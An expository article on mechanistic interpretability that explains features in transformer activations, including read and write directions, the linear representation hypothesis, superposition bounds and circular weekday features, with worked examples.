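# Linear and Nonlinear Features in Transformer Activations: How They Relate and How to Trace a Computation Through Them

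## What is a feature of a transformer's activations?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes these probabilities in many layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its activations and its weights, the fixed numbers learned in training that are used to compute the activations. Researchers in this field usually describe a network in terms of features. A feature is a quantity computed from the activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the language of a text or the colour of an object in a picture.

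### From one token to a prediction

Suppose the input is "a speech by Barack". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. Let $t_i$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which vocabulary entry stands at position $i$, and let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix. The lookup is then

$$h_{0,i} = W_E\, t_i$$

This is the first activation vector for "Barack". It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

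From here on, each layer only adds to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers read from it and write to it. After $\ell$ layers it holds

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{0,i} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_{k,i} + m_{k,i} \right)$$

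where $a_{k,i}$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ added at position $i$, and $m_{k,i}$ is what the MLP part added.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs simply add up. A single head contributes

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_{k-1,j}$$

The matrix $W_V$ extracts part of the vector at each position $j$ up to the current one, the weights $A_{ij}$ fix how much of each extract to take, and $W_O$ writes the mixture into the stream at position $i$. The weights come from a separate comparison of the two positions:

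$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{(W_Q h_{k-1,i}) \cdot (W_K h_{k-1,j})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \right)$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors the head uses internally, often 64 or 128. Such a head could add to the vector at "Barack" the information that the word "speech" came earlier.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position alone. With $h'$ for the stream after attention has added its part,

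$$m_{k,i} = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h'_{k,i} + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one neuron. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives every vocabulary entry a score, its logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

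$$z_i = W_U\, h_{L,i}$$

The logits are also a sum, because everything before them was a sum. One term is $W_U W_E t_i$, the path that skips every layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that this term tends to represent word-pair statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. For a fixed input, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats it as approximately an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) with one extra scale factor, and folds the affine part into the neighbouring matrices. The scale factor still changes from input to input, which matters little for keeping track of the terms but more for calculating exact values. Current models also change some of the components. For example, Llama 3 uses gated MLPs, and DeepSeek-V3 routes each token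 through a few of many "expert" MLPs, but both keep the additive stream.

### The function and the property

The individual entries of the residual stream have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different entries. So a description of the stream needs functions of the whole vector. A feature function is a map

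$$f: \mathbb{R}^d \to V$$

from an activation vector with $d$ entries to a value, which may be a number, an angle or a point on a curve. A linear feature has the form $f(h) = r \cdot h + b$. The angle of $h$ in some plane is also a feature function, though not a linear one.

The property that the feature tracks is something else: a function $y(x)$ of the input text $x$. Whether the text is in French is a fact about the text, and it would remain one if nobody had ever built a network. The feature tracks the property when $f(h(x))$ comes close to $y(x)$ over some stated set of inputs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, build this into their definition for the linear case. One fixes a model, a place in it, a property and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, and then asks whether some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ achieve

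$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \text{loss}\big( W h(x) + b,\; y(x) \big) \right] \le \varepsilon$$

for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen beforehand. Drop any of these choices and the claim no longer has a definite truth value. Even when the condition holds, it shows only that the information is there to read. Whether later layers use it is a separate claim, and needs separate evidence.

Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for both the function and the property. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use philosophers' terms for the two. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. Confusing them can lead readers to assume that a large value of a "furriness" feature means there is a lot of fur in the input, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding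 in Large Language Models* (2025) warns is not always true.

How accurately a linear readout recovers a property from a transformer's activations can depend on how the property is defined. Researchers fitted linear readouts to the activations of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Readouts for whether a given square held a black or a white piece were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers instead fitted readouts for whether the piece belonged to the player or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers, as Lee and colleagues report. The relation between the two properties helps explain the gap. Let $c = +1$ for a black piece and $-1$ for a white one, and $p = +1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Ownership is then the product $cp$, and colour is ownership times $p$. Even if weighted sums of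 the activations can give both ownership and the player to move, a weighted sum generally cannot give their product, which is colour.

A feature can be a nonlinear function of the input and still be a linear function of the activations. In Othello, moves flip captured pieces, so finding out who owns a square requires replaying the game. No weighted sum over the list of moves would give the owner, but a weighted sum over the activations does, because the earlier layers have already computed the board from the moves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say more generally in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vectors is linear.

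A feature is nonlinear if its value is not an affine function of the activation vector, however simple or difficult the property is to compute from the text. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) defines a feature of a network's input vector as $\sigma(v \cdot x)$, a dot product with one direction followed by a one-variable function. If $\sigma$ is a threshold such as ReLU, the feature is not affine, but it still depends on a single direction, and most researchers group such features with the linear ones.

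### Read directions and write directions

A linear feature involves two vectors that are easy to confuse. The read direction $r$ is the vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value. The write direction $w$ is the vector the network adds to the activation when the feature is present.

Take a stream with only two dimensions and two features, with write directions

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

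If feature 1 has value 2 and feature 2 has value 5, the activation is $h = 2w_1 + 5w_2 = (5, 4)$. Reading feature 1 with its own write direction gives $w_1 \cdot h = 5$ instead of 2, because $w_2$ partly points the same way. The correct read direction must give 1 on $w_1$ and 0 on $w_2$, so it is $r_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which gives $r_1 \cdot h = 5 - 3 = 2$. For feature 2, the read direction is $r_2 = (0, 1.25)$, which gives $r_2 \cdot h = 5$.

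To raise feature 1 by one unit, we can add $w_1$. This moves the activation to $(6, 4)$, where feature 1 is 3 and feature 2 is still 5. Adding $r_1$ instead moves it to $(6, 3.25)$, where feature 1 overshoots to about 3.56 and feature 2 drops to about 4.06. Read and write directions are the same when the write directions are at right angles and have length one. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the usual working assumption that feature vectors are nearly at right angles, so the dot product with a feature's own vector roughly returns its coefficient. When there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, the features cannot all have exact read directions like $r_1$.

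The network's weights contain both kinds of vector. An MLP neuron reads from the stream through one row of $W_1$ and writes to it through one column of $W_2$, and the two need not point in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these may delete information from the stream. For a feature spread over several neurons, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) lists each neuron's share in the feature as $z$ and computes two stream directions from it. The one computed through the MLP's input weights is what the layer reads to produce the feature, and the one computed through its output weights is what the layer then writes.

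Researchers who have only activations must also choose between read and write directions. They can fit a probe, which is a simple model relating activations to a property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes decoding probes, which predict the property from the activation, from encoding probes, which predict the activation from the property. A linear decoding probe yields something like a read direction, and an encoding probe yields something like a write direction.

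Most published probes are of the decoding kind, and the vector that such a probe finds may not be the best one to add to the activations to steer the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives this caution even though its probes predict well from the activations whether a chain of reasoning will succeed, with a score of about 0.94 by the end (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wattenberg and Viégas offer a further reason for caution, which they call speculative. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. Toxic content then shows up along two directions, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. A probe fitted on the vectors of harmless final words would find only $Av$, and subtracting $Av$ would leave $v$ untouched.

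### Three uses of the word, and how many features a layer has

Even when everyone keeps function and property apart, "feature" has at least three uses.

Some people use "feature" to mean a step of the algorithm that the network runs, like a variable in a computer program. This is the most ambitious definition and the hardest to satisfy. In a small network trained on modular addition, researchers first described the MLP as multiplying sines and cosines, but later work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral. The steps were hard to identify even in this small network, so they are unlikely to be obvious in a large language model.

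Others use "feature" to mean a salient property that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate with sensible effects on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They add that the same concept may have several such structures. A single direction can switch a model's refusals on and off, for instance, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

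In the third use, the features are assumed from the start. Elhage and colleagues wanted to study how a network packs many features into few dimensions, so they generated the features themselves as a list of random numbers, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because they chose the features, there is no question of whether these are the true ones.

A toy example shows how much the uses can differ. A model classifies pictures of objects into four types: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. At one layer its activation has two main coordinates, colour (+1 for blue, −1 for red) and shape (+1 for egg, −1 for cube), so the four types are at the corners of a square, with blue eggs at $(1, 1)$ and red cubes at $(-1, -1)$. Smaller details, such as a furry surface or a slight translucence, shift each picture's activation a little. The researcher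 has twenty pictures.

The layer can be described as having two, four or twenty features. The two features are colour and shape. With four, each type of object has its own vector, exactly one is active at a time, and the sum lands on the same corner. With twenty, each picture has its own vector, and the description also captures the fur. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds activations from as few active features as possible, might well learn four or twenty features rather than two, since then only one is active per picture.

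The choice also affects which features count as linear. Colour and shape are each a single coordinate, with 1 for blue and 1 for egg, so the four combinations are the corners of a square. For any affine function, the values at one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the values at the other pair. "Blue egg" is 1 on blue eggs and 0 on everything else, so its sums are 1 and 0, and it is not an affine function of the two coordinates. Representing it requires either a threshold, $\max(0,\ \text{colour} + \text{shape} - 1)$, or a third dimension that lifts the four corners out of their common plane. Anyone who claims that a network has or lacks nonlinear features should therefore list the features they mean.

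*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the features sparse autoencoders learn are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that one true decomposition exists. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. That seems right, but it does not make all descriptions equally good. For example, suppose a purple egg produces an activation at $(0, 1)$. On the two-feature description, this represents an egg of indeterminate colour. On the four-feature description, with the threshold above, no feature is active. The two descriptions agree at the corners but differ here, and we can measure what the next layer does with $(0, 1)$.

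Explaining a model's output through features involves three tasks. The first is to name the features, which means choosing feature functions and stating which property each one tracks, and over which inputs. The second is to describe how features depend on each other within a layer, how an MLP turns old features into new ones, and how attention carries them from one position to another. These relations matter because a list of active features is rarely enough. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a scene is represented as just the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector, a duck on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara on a duck. The third task is to chain these relations, layer by layer, from the tokens to the logits, and to check that the chain accounts for the output pattern being explained, such as the model's tendency to answer "cube" when the picture shows one.

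## What does it mean to say that a feature is a direction?

The usual way to specify a feature is to give a direction in activation space. Researchers justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores properties of its input as directions. The phrase has spread quickly: Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hypothesis as

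$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $h(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen place in the model, $\rho_j(x)$ is a number that measures property $j$ in the text, and $w_j$ is the write direction for that property. For a French newspaper report about tennis, the sum would include a vector for French, a vector for tennis and many others.

### Adding, scaling and reading

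Under this formula, features add. When two properties are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and neither vector changes because the other is there. Intensity also scales, so a text that is twice as much about tennis gets twice as much of the tennis vector. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls these properties "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling", and takes them to define a linear representation. They matter because of what happens when a weight matrix $W$ acts on a sum:

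$$W(\rho_1 w_1 + \rho_2 w_2) = \rho_1 W w_1 + \rho_2 W w_2$$

If features add and scale, one can follow each feature through a weight matrix separately and add the results at the end. Olah thinks that if they did not, basic questions such as how to interpret the weights would be open again.

He is much less worried about whether every feature is one-dimensional, which earlier statements of the hypothesis had confused with linearity. A feature could occupy a plane and still add to other features and grow with intensity. Most methods would need only small changes to handle such a feature.

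Neither property guarantees that anyone can read the features back. Olah considered making "almost linearly readable" a third condition but was unsure that it belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a separate hypothesis, which they call linear accessibility. It requires a read direction $r_i$ for each feature such that $r_i \cdot h(x)$ is within some error $\epsilon$ of $\rho_i(x)$ on all inputs in a stated set. If the formula for $h(x)$ holds exactly, the reading is

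$$r_i \cdot h(x) = (r_i \cdot w_i)\,\rho_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} (r_i \cdot w_j)\,\rho_j(x)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. For an accurate reading, $r_i \cdot w_i$ should be close to 1 and $r_i \cdot w_j$ close to 0 for every other feature $j$. The formula places no condition on $w_i \cdot w_j$, the overlap between two write directions.

Garg and colleagues use this freedom to build a strange-looking example. Start with vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m, a, b$ of length one that are all nearly at right angles to each other, and let

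$$w_i = c_i + 3a, \qquad r_i = c_i + 3b$$

Then $r_i \cdot w_i \approx 1$ and $r_i \cdot w_j \approx 0$, so every feature is easy to read. But any two write directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two read directions, while the read and write directions of the same feature have a cosine of about 0.1. A researcher who saw only the write directions might wrongly conclude that the features can't be read separately. The example depends on long vectors. If all read and write directions have length close to one and the readings are accurate, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

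### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Lee and colleagues discuss a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form is that some features are directions, and the strong form is that all features a network uses are directions. Several counterexamples in the literature refute the strong form, such as the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week.

The weak form has the opposite problem. It claims only that some features are linear, so finding a curved or tangled feature doesn't refute it. A single well-established linear feature makes it true, and researchers have found many. But it doesn't tell us whether the next feature is linear, which is what people want to use it for. Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers that use the phrase do so to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder, often for a different feature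 in a different model.

Evidence from one study does not easily transfer to another. One study of "gender" may use pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another may use sentences about nurses, so the same label can refer to two different properties. Even for the same kind of property, results depend on the test set. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger and more varied one.

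In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues propose testing one claim at a time instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. Their definition of a linear feature specifies a model, a location in it, a property and a dataset. It covers claims about formation, the step from the input to the activation. Claims about use concern the step from the activation to the output. To support a claim about use, researchers change the feature in the activation and check that the output changes in the corresponding way.

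Saying where in the network a feature is linear would clear up one confusion. Several mathematical arguments for linear representations apply to the last layer, because they start from the model's final step, which takes the dot product of the activation with one vector per vocabulary entry. In experiments, however, linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle of the network. One study of a 28-layer model found the best results at layer 15 for properties such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

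Whether a linear description works also depends on the feature. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two open language models, an affine map can take a country's vector to its capital's vector, but no comparable map works from companies to their chief executives. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues traced this difference to how often the two names occur together in the training data.

This version of the hypothesis is an improvement because it can fail, but its test is easy to pass on a small dataset. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, and the activations are linearly independent, some linear function fits any property exactly, including a random one. The probe therefore has to succeed on inputs that were not used to fit it. The test also shows only that a linear function can read the property from the activation. A property could pass even if the activation were not a sum of feature vectors,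 so following features through weight matrices requires separate evidence that the activation is such a sum.

### What the Othello probes showed

Whether a model seems to represent something linearly can depend on which feature one probes for, and the standard example is OthelloGPT. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reported that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about 99 per cent of the time. Linear probes for black and white had done poorly, which could have suggested that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

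So a low score for a linear probe is evidence only that one labelling of the data is not linearly represented on one set of inputs. Changing the inputs can change the result, even if the model and the labels stay the same. Suppose we keep the labels "black" and "white" but include only positions in which Black is to move. On these positions "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so the successful probe for "mine" also classifies colour. If these positions make up half of the original data and the probe's overall error rate is 1 per cent, its error rate on this half is at most 2 per cent. Colour is then linearly represented on the restricted dataset, although it is not on the full one.

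Defenders of the strong form can also use the Othello example to argue that whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, the researcher chose the wrong feature and the right one is still to be found. Sometimes this is correct, as it was for Othello. But a search through enough definitions may well turn up one that a linear probe can read, whether or not the network computes with it. The main safeguard is the test of use, which is to change the newly defined feature and see whether the model's moves change.

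### Directions under a change of coordinates

Even after these choices, "direction" can refer to different mathematical objects. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. Some are about displacements, such as the difference between two activations; some are about probes, which turn an activation into a number; and some are about the full decomposition of an activation into feature vectors. A computer stores both a displacement and a probe as a list of $d$ numbers, but the two lists change differently when the coordinates change.

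Whether a probe points in the same direction as a steering vector depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations, but the amount by which adding the steering vector changes the probe's reading does not. Suppose the steering vector is $v = (1, 1)$ and the probe is $r = (1, 1)$. Their cosine is 1, and adding $v$ raises the probe's reading by $r \cdot v = 2$. If we describe the same activations in new coordinates where the first entry is twice as large, the steering vector becomes $(2, 1)$, and the probe has to become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same readings as before. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine has fallen to 0.8.

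Yao and colleagues ask four questions about each claim: which coordinate changes leave the representation the same for the purposes of the claim, what kind of object the claim concerns, what procedure produced the object, and what is being claimed about it. The "group action" in their title is the set of permitted coordinate changes together with its effect on the object. A larger set leaves fewer quantities unchanged. Each row of the table permits fewer changes than the row above it, so any quantity preserved in one row is also preserved in every row below it.

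| Permitted changes of coordinates | Quantities that keep their values |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank of the centred activations; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Angles and cosines between directions; ratios of distances |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Lengths and distances; reconstruction error; size of an intervention |

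In their 2024 work on refusal, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a difference between mean activations and used this vector in two interventions. They added it to the activations, where its length mattered, and separately removed the activations' component along it, where only the line through the vector mattered. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that the combined conclusion, that there is a single refusal direction, is stronger than either operation establishes.

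The model's design can also make the choice of coordinates irrelevant. Attention scores depend on dot products between a query $W_Q h_i$ and a key $W_K h_j$. If we replace $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$ for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, every score and the model's output stay the same, but the angles between keys can change completely. An explanation that relies on these angles therefore describes one of many equivalent ways to write the model's weights. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which allows fewer choices of $\Lambda$, but Yao and colleagues show that the problem remains. The replacement does not change the residual stream, so it is no reason to distrust cosines there.

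One can object that a researcher always studies one particular set of weights, and its angles are real facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but add that these facts need checking across training runs before anyone generalises from them. This seems reasonable. A single model's own coordinates are enough for tracing a computation in it, as long as the trace relies on products such as $r_i \cdot w_j$ and not on how similar two vectors look.

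### Superposition in two small codes

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles. If the formula assigns nonzero directions to more than $d$ features, some of them must overlap. Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with that of some other feature in the set, and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. They measure the accuracy by

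$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the feature}}$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average.

A neuron that responds to several features is not enough to show superposition. If two feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap.

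The smallest real case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

The write directions are $+1$ and $-1$. One decoder reads $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only $f_1$ is on, $h = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0, as they should be. If only $f_2$ is on, $h = -1$ and the readings are 0 and 1. The decoder fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$ and it reports neither. This happens with probability $p^2$, and each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so

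$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

No linear readout comes close. The best achievable $R^2$ for an affine function of $h$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, which gives

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

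for every $p$. Making the features rarer does not help, because a linear readout of $f_1$ also responds whenever $f_2$ is on alone. The features here add perfectly, so the representation is linear, but reading them accurately takes a nonlinear function. A weak linear probe is therefore compatible with a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly.

Sharing the dimension gives a lower error if the features are rare enough. The shared code has a total squared error of $2p^2$. A network that stored only $f_1$ and always output 0 for $f_2$ would have an error of $p$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below one half. If that network instead always output the average value of $f_2$, sharing would be better only when $p$ is below one third.

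The other code puts three features into two dimensions. Their write directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The features can take any value from zero upwards. When only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are

$$\left(t,\ -\tfrac{t}{2},\ -\tfrac{t}{2}\right)$$

and a ReLU removes the two negative numbers. The reading is exact at every intensity.

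When features 1 and 2 are both active with value $t$, the dot products are $(t/2,\ t/2,\ -t)$. The ReLU now picks out the right features but gives each only half its value. A cleverer decoder would still succeed: multiply the three dot products by $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and subtract the smallest of them from all three, which gives $(t, t, 0)$. When all three features are equally active, however, the directions cancel:

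$$h = t\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = 0$$

This is also the activation when no feature is active, so no decoder of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

Networks can learn such arrangements through training. In the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, small networks learned to compress random sparse features and reconstruct them with a ReLU. The feature directions formed opposite pairs and triangles like these, as well as pentagons and tetrahedra. The shapes depend on the training objective and on which features occur together, so language models won't necessarily form the same ones.

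### How many dimensions a readout needs

Some overlap is unavoidable for any arrangement. For $m$ write directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, with $m > d$,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

The triangle meets this bound exactly, because its six ordered pairs each contribute $\tfrac{1}{4}$, for a total of 1.5. The error this overlap causes depends on the features. Shi and colleagues consider features that are all active at once, with uncorrelated values of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For such features, every linear readout has a total expected squared error of at least $\sigma^2(m-d)$. Storing more features than dimensions is useful only if the features have more structure than this, and most theories assume that structure is sparsity.

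Garg and colleagues work out how much sparsity buys. They allow at most $k$ of the $m$ features to be nonzero on any input, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and require a linear readout to have an error below $\epsilon$ for every feature on every such input. They prove that

$$d = O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log m}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

dimensions are enough, and that any arrangement needs at least

$$d = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

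The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors, and the constant in the lower bound depends on $\epsilon$. The lower bound holds for $\epsilon > \sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, that is, when only a small fraction of the features are active.

The proof that this many dimensions are enough uses random directions. With $d$ proportional to $(\log m)/\mu^2$, all pairs are likely to overlap by less than $\mu$. If each feature's write direction is also its read direction, $k$ active features can shift a reading by at most $k\mu$, so setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ keeps the shift to at most $\epsilon$.

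The lower bound is harder to prove because read and write directions may differ. The $m \times m$ matrix of all products $r_i \cdot w_j$ has diagonal entries close to 1, but its rank is at most $d$. If $d$ is too small, a theorem by Noga Alon implies that every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than $\epsilon/k$. Such pairs must then be so common that some feature has at least $2k$ others that each shift its reading by this much. At least $k$ of them shift it with the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features produces an error above $\epsilon$.

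With a nonlinear decoder, far fewer dimensions can be enough. Classical results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, give

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

for exact recovery. The decoder considers all lists of feature values that would produce the activation and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This works for suitable write directions, and random ones usually qualify. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width, whereas for a linear readout it roughly quadruples it.

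A single ReLU does not close this gap. Garg and colleagues study readouts that decide whether on/off features are present by applying a linear map, a bias and an increasing activation function. They prove the same lower bound for these readouts, of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$, provided $k < \sqrt{m}$. A ReLU did much better than any linear readout on the code $h = f_1 - f_2$, but its error was averaged and both features were rarely on, whereas the theorem requires success on every combination of up to $k$ features.

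The difference between average and worst case is large at realistic sizes. With a million features, 20 of them active, the constants from the proof imply that the random construction needs about 350,000 dimensions to guarantee an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{4}$, while large models have tens of thousands. But in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/64$, and 20 such overlaps with random signs add up to an error of about $\sqrt{20}/64 \approx 0.07$. Typical readings can therefore be good even when the worst-case theorem gives no guarantee. Whether they are good in a trained model depends on whether features that often occur together have small overlaps.

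For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of features can grow exponentially with $d$, even if each feature must be read out linearly. But the next layer cannot read them all separately. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with $d_2$ neurons has only $d_2$ linear probes, which suggests that layers do more than pick out individual features.

### Is there one correct set of directions?

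All these results start from known feature directions. In a language model nobody knows them in advance, and several sets might describe the same activations equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out conditions under which one set is special. They postulate that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions of length one, with coefficients that are never negative. They also require that for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

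$$\Big\lVert \sum_j v_j w_j \Big\rVert \ge \gamma\, \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two different lists of $K$ active features differ in at most $2K$ places, so this condition prevents them from producing the same activation. The triangle code satisfies it for $K = 1$ but not for $K = 2$, because its three directions sum to zero.

If the inputs are also varied enough, the directions are what Peng and colleagues call atomic. No other set that meets the same kind of condition can describe all activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A set with fewer directions in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort at first, but mentioning a tree in a field then takes two words, the invented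 one and another for "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been better.

If atomic features exist, sparse autoencoders that are too small to learn them all should learn the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should learn these and more. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in the autoencoder with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share that matched was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.

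These matches are hard to explain if the learned features are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence for atoms, because common topics in the training texts could cause different autoencoders to learn similar features even if the activations were not exact sums of a fixed set of atoms. The uniqueness theorem also requires every combination of $K$ features to occur together on some input, but many features exclude each other. For example, a single token cannot be both "Monday" and "Tuesday". The theorem therefore gives no reason to represent the days of the week as seven separate directions rather than one feature with seven values.

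## Which features are not single directions?

Some language models place the days of the week on a circle in activation space, so you can recover the day by computing an angle. Angles are one of several kinds of nonlinear feature function. In the table, $r$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are read directions, and $c$ is a centroid, the average activation over a class of inputs. The function atan2 returns the angle of a point from its two coordinates.

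| Kind | Formula | A property it could track |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $\max(0,\ r \cdot h - b)$ | Whether the day is Tuesday |
| Product | $(r_1 \cdot h)(r_2 \cdot h)$ | Colour of an Othello piece, from its owner and the player to move |
| Radius | $\sqrt{(r_1 \cdot h)^2 + (r_2 \cdot h)^2}$ | How strongly a token refers to a weekday |
| Angle | $\operatorname{atan2}(r_2 \cdot h,\ r_1 \cdot h)$ | Which weekday it is |
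| Distance to a centroid | $\lVert h - c \rVert$ | How typical a text is of French prose |
| Region membership | 1 if every entry of $Wh + b$ has a prescribed sign, otherwise 0 | Which neurons the activation switches on |

Distances are less exotic than they look. To find out which of two centroids is nearer, one can compare squared distances:

$$\lVert h - c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert h - c_2 \rVert^2 = 2(c_2 - c_1) \cdot h + \lVert c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_2 \rVert^2$$

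The right-hand side is affine in $h$, so a nearest-centroid classifier only compares linear readouts, even though the distance to any one centroid is nonlinear in $h$.

### A week on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day $k$ at

$$h_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday is then at $(1, 0)$, Tuesday at about $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Thursday at $(-0.90, 0.43)$.

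"Is it Tuesday?" needs only one direction. Take Tuesday's own vector $h_1$ as the read direction. Its dot product is 1 with Tuesday, 0.623 with Monday and Wednesday, and lower with the other days. So

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_1 \cdot h - 0.623}{0.377}\right)$$

is 1 on Tuesday and 0 on every other day.

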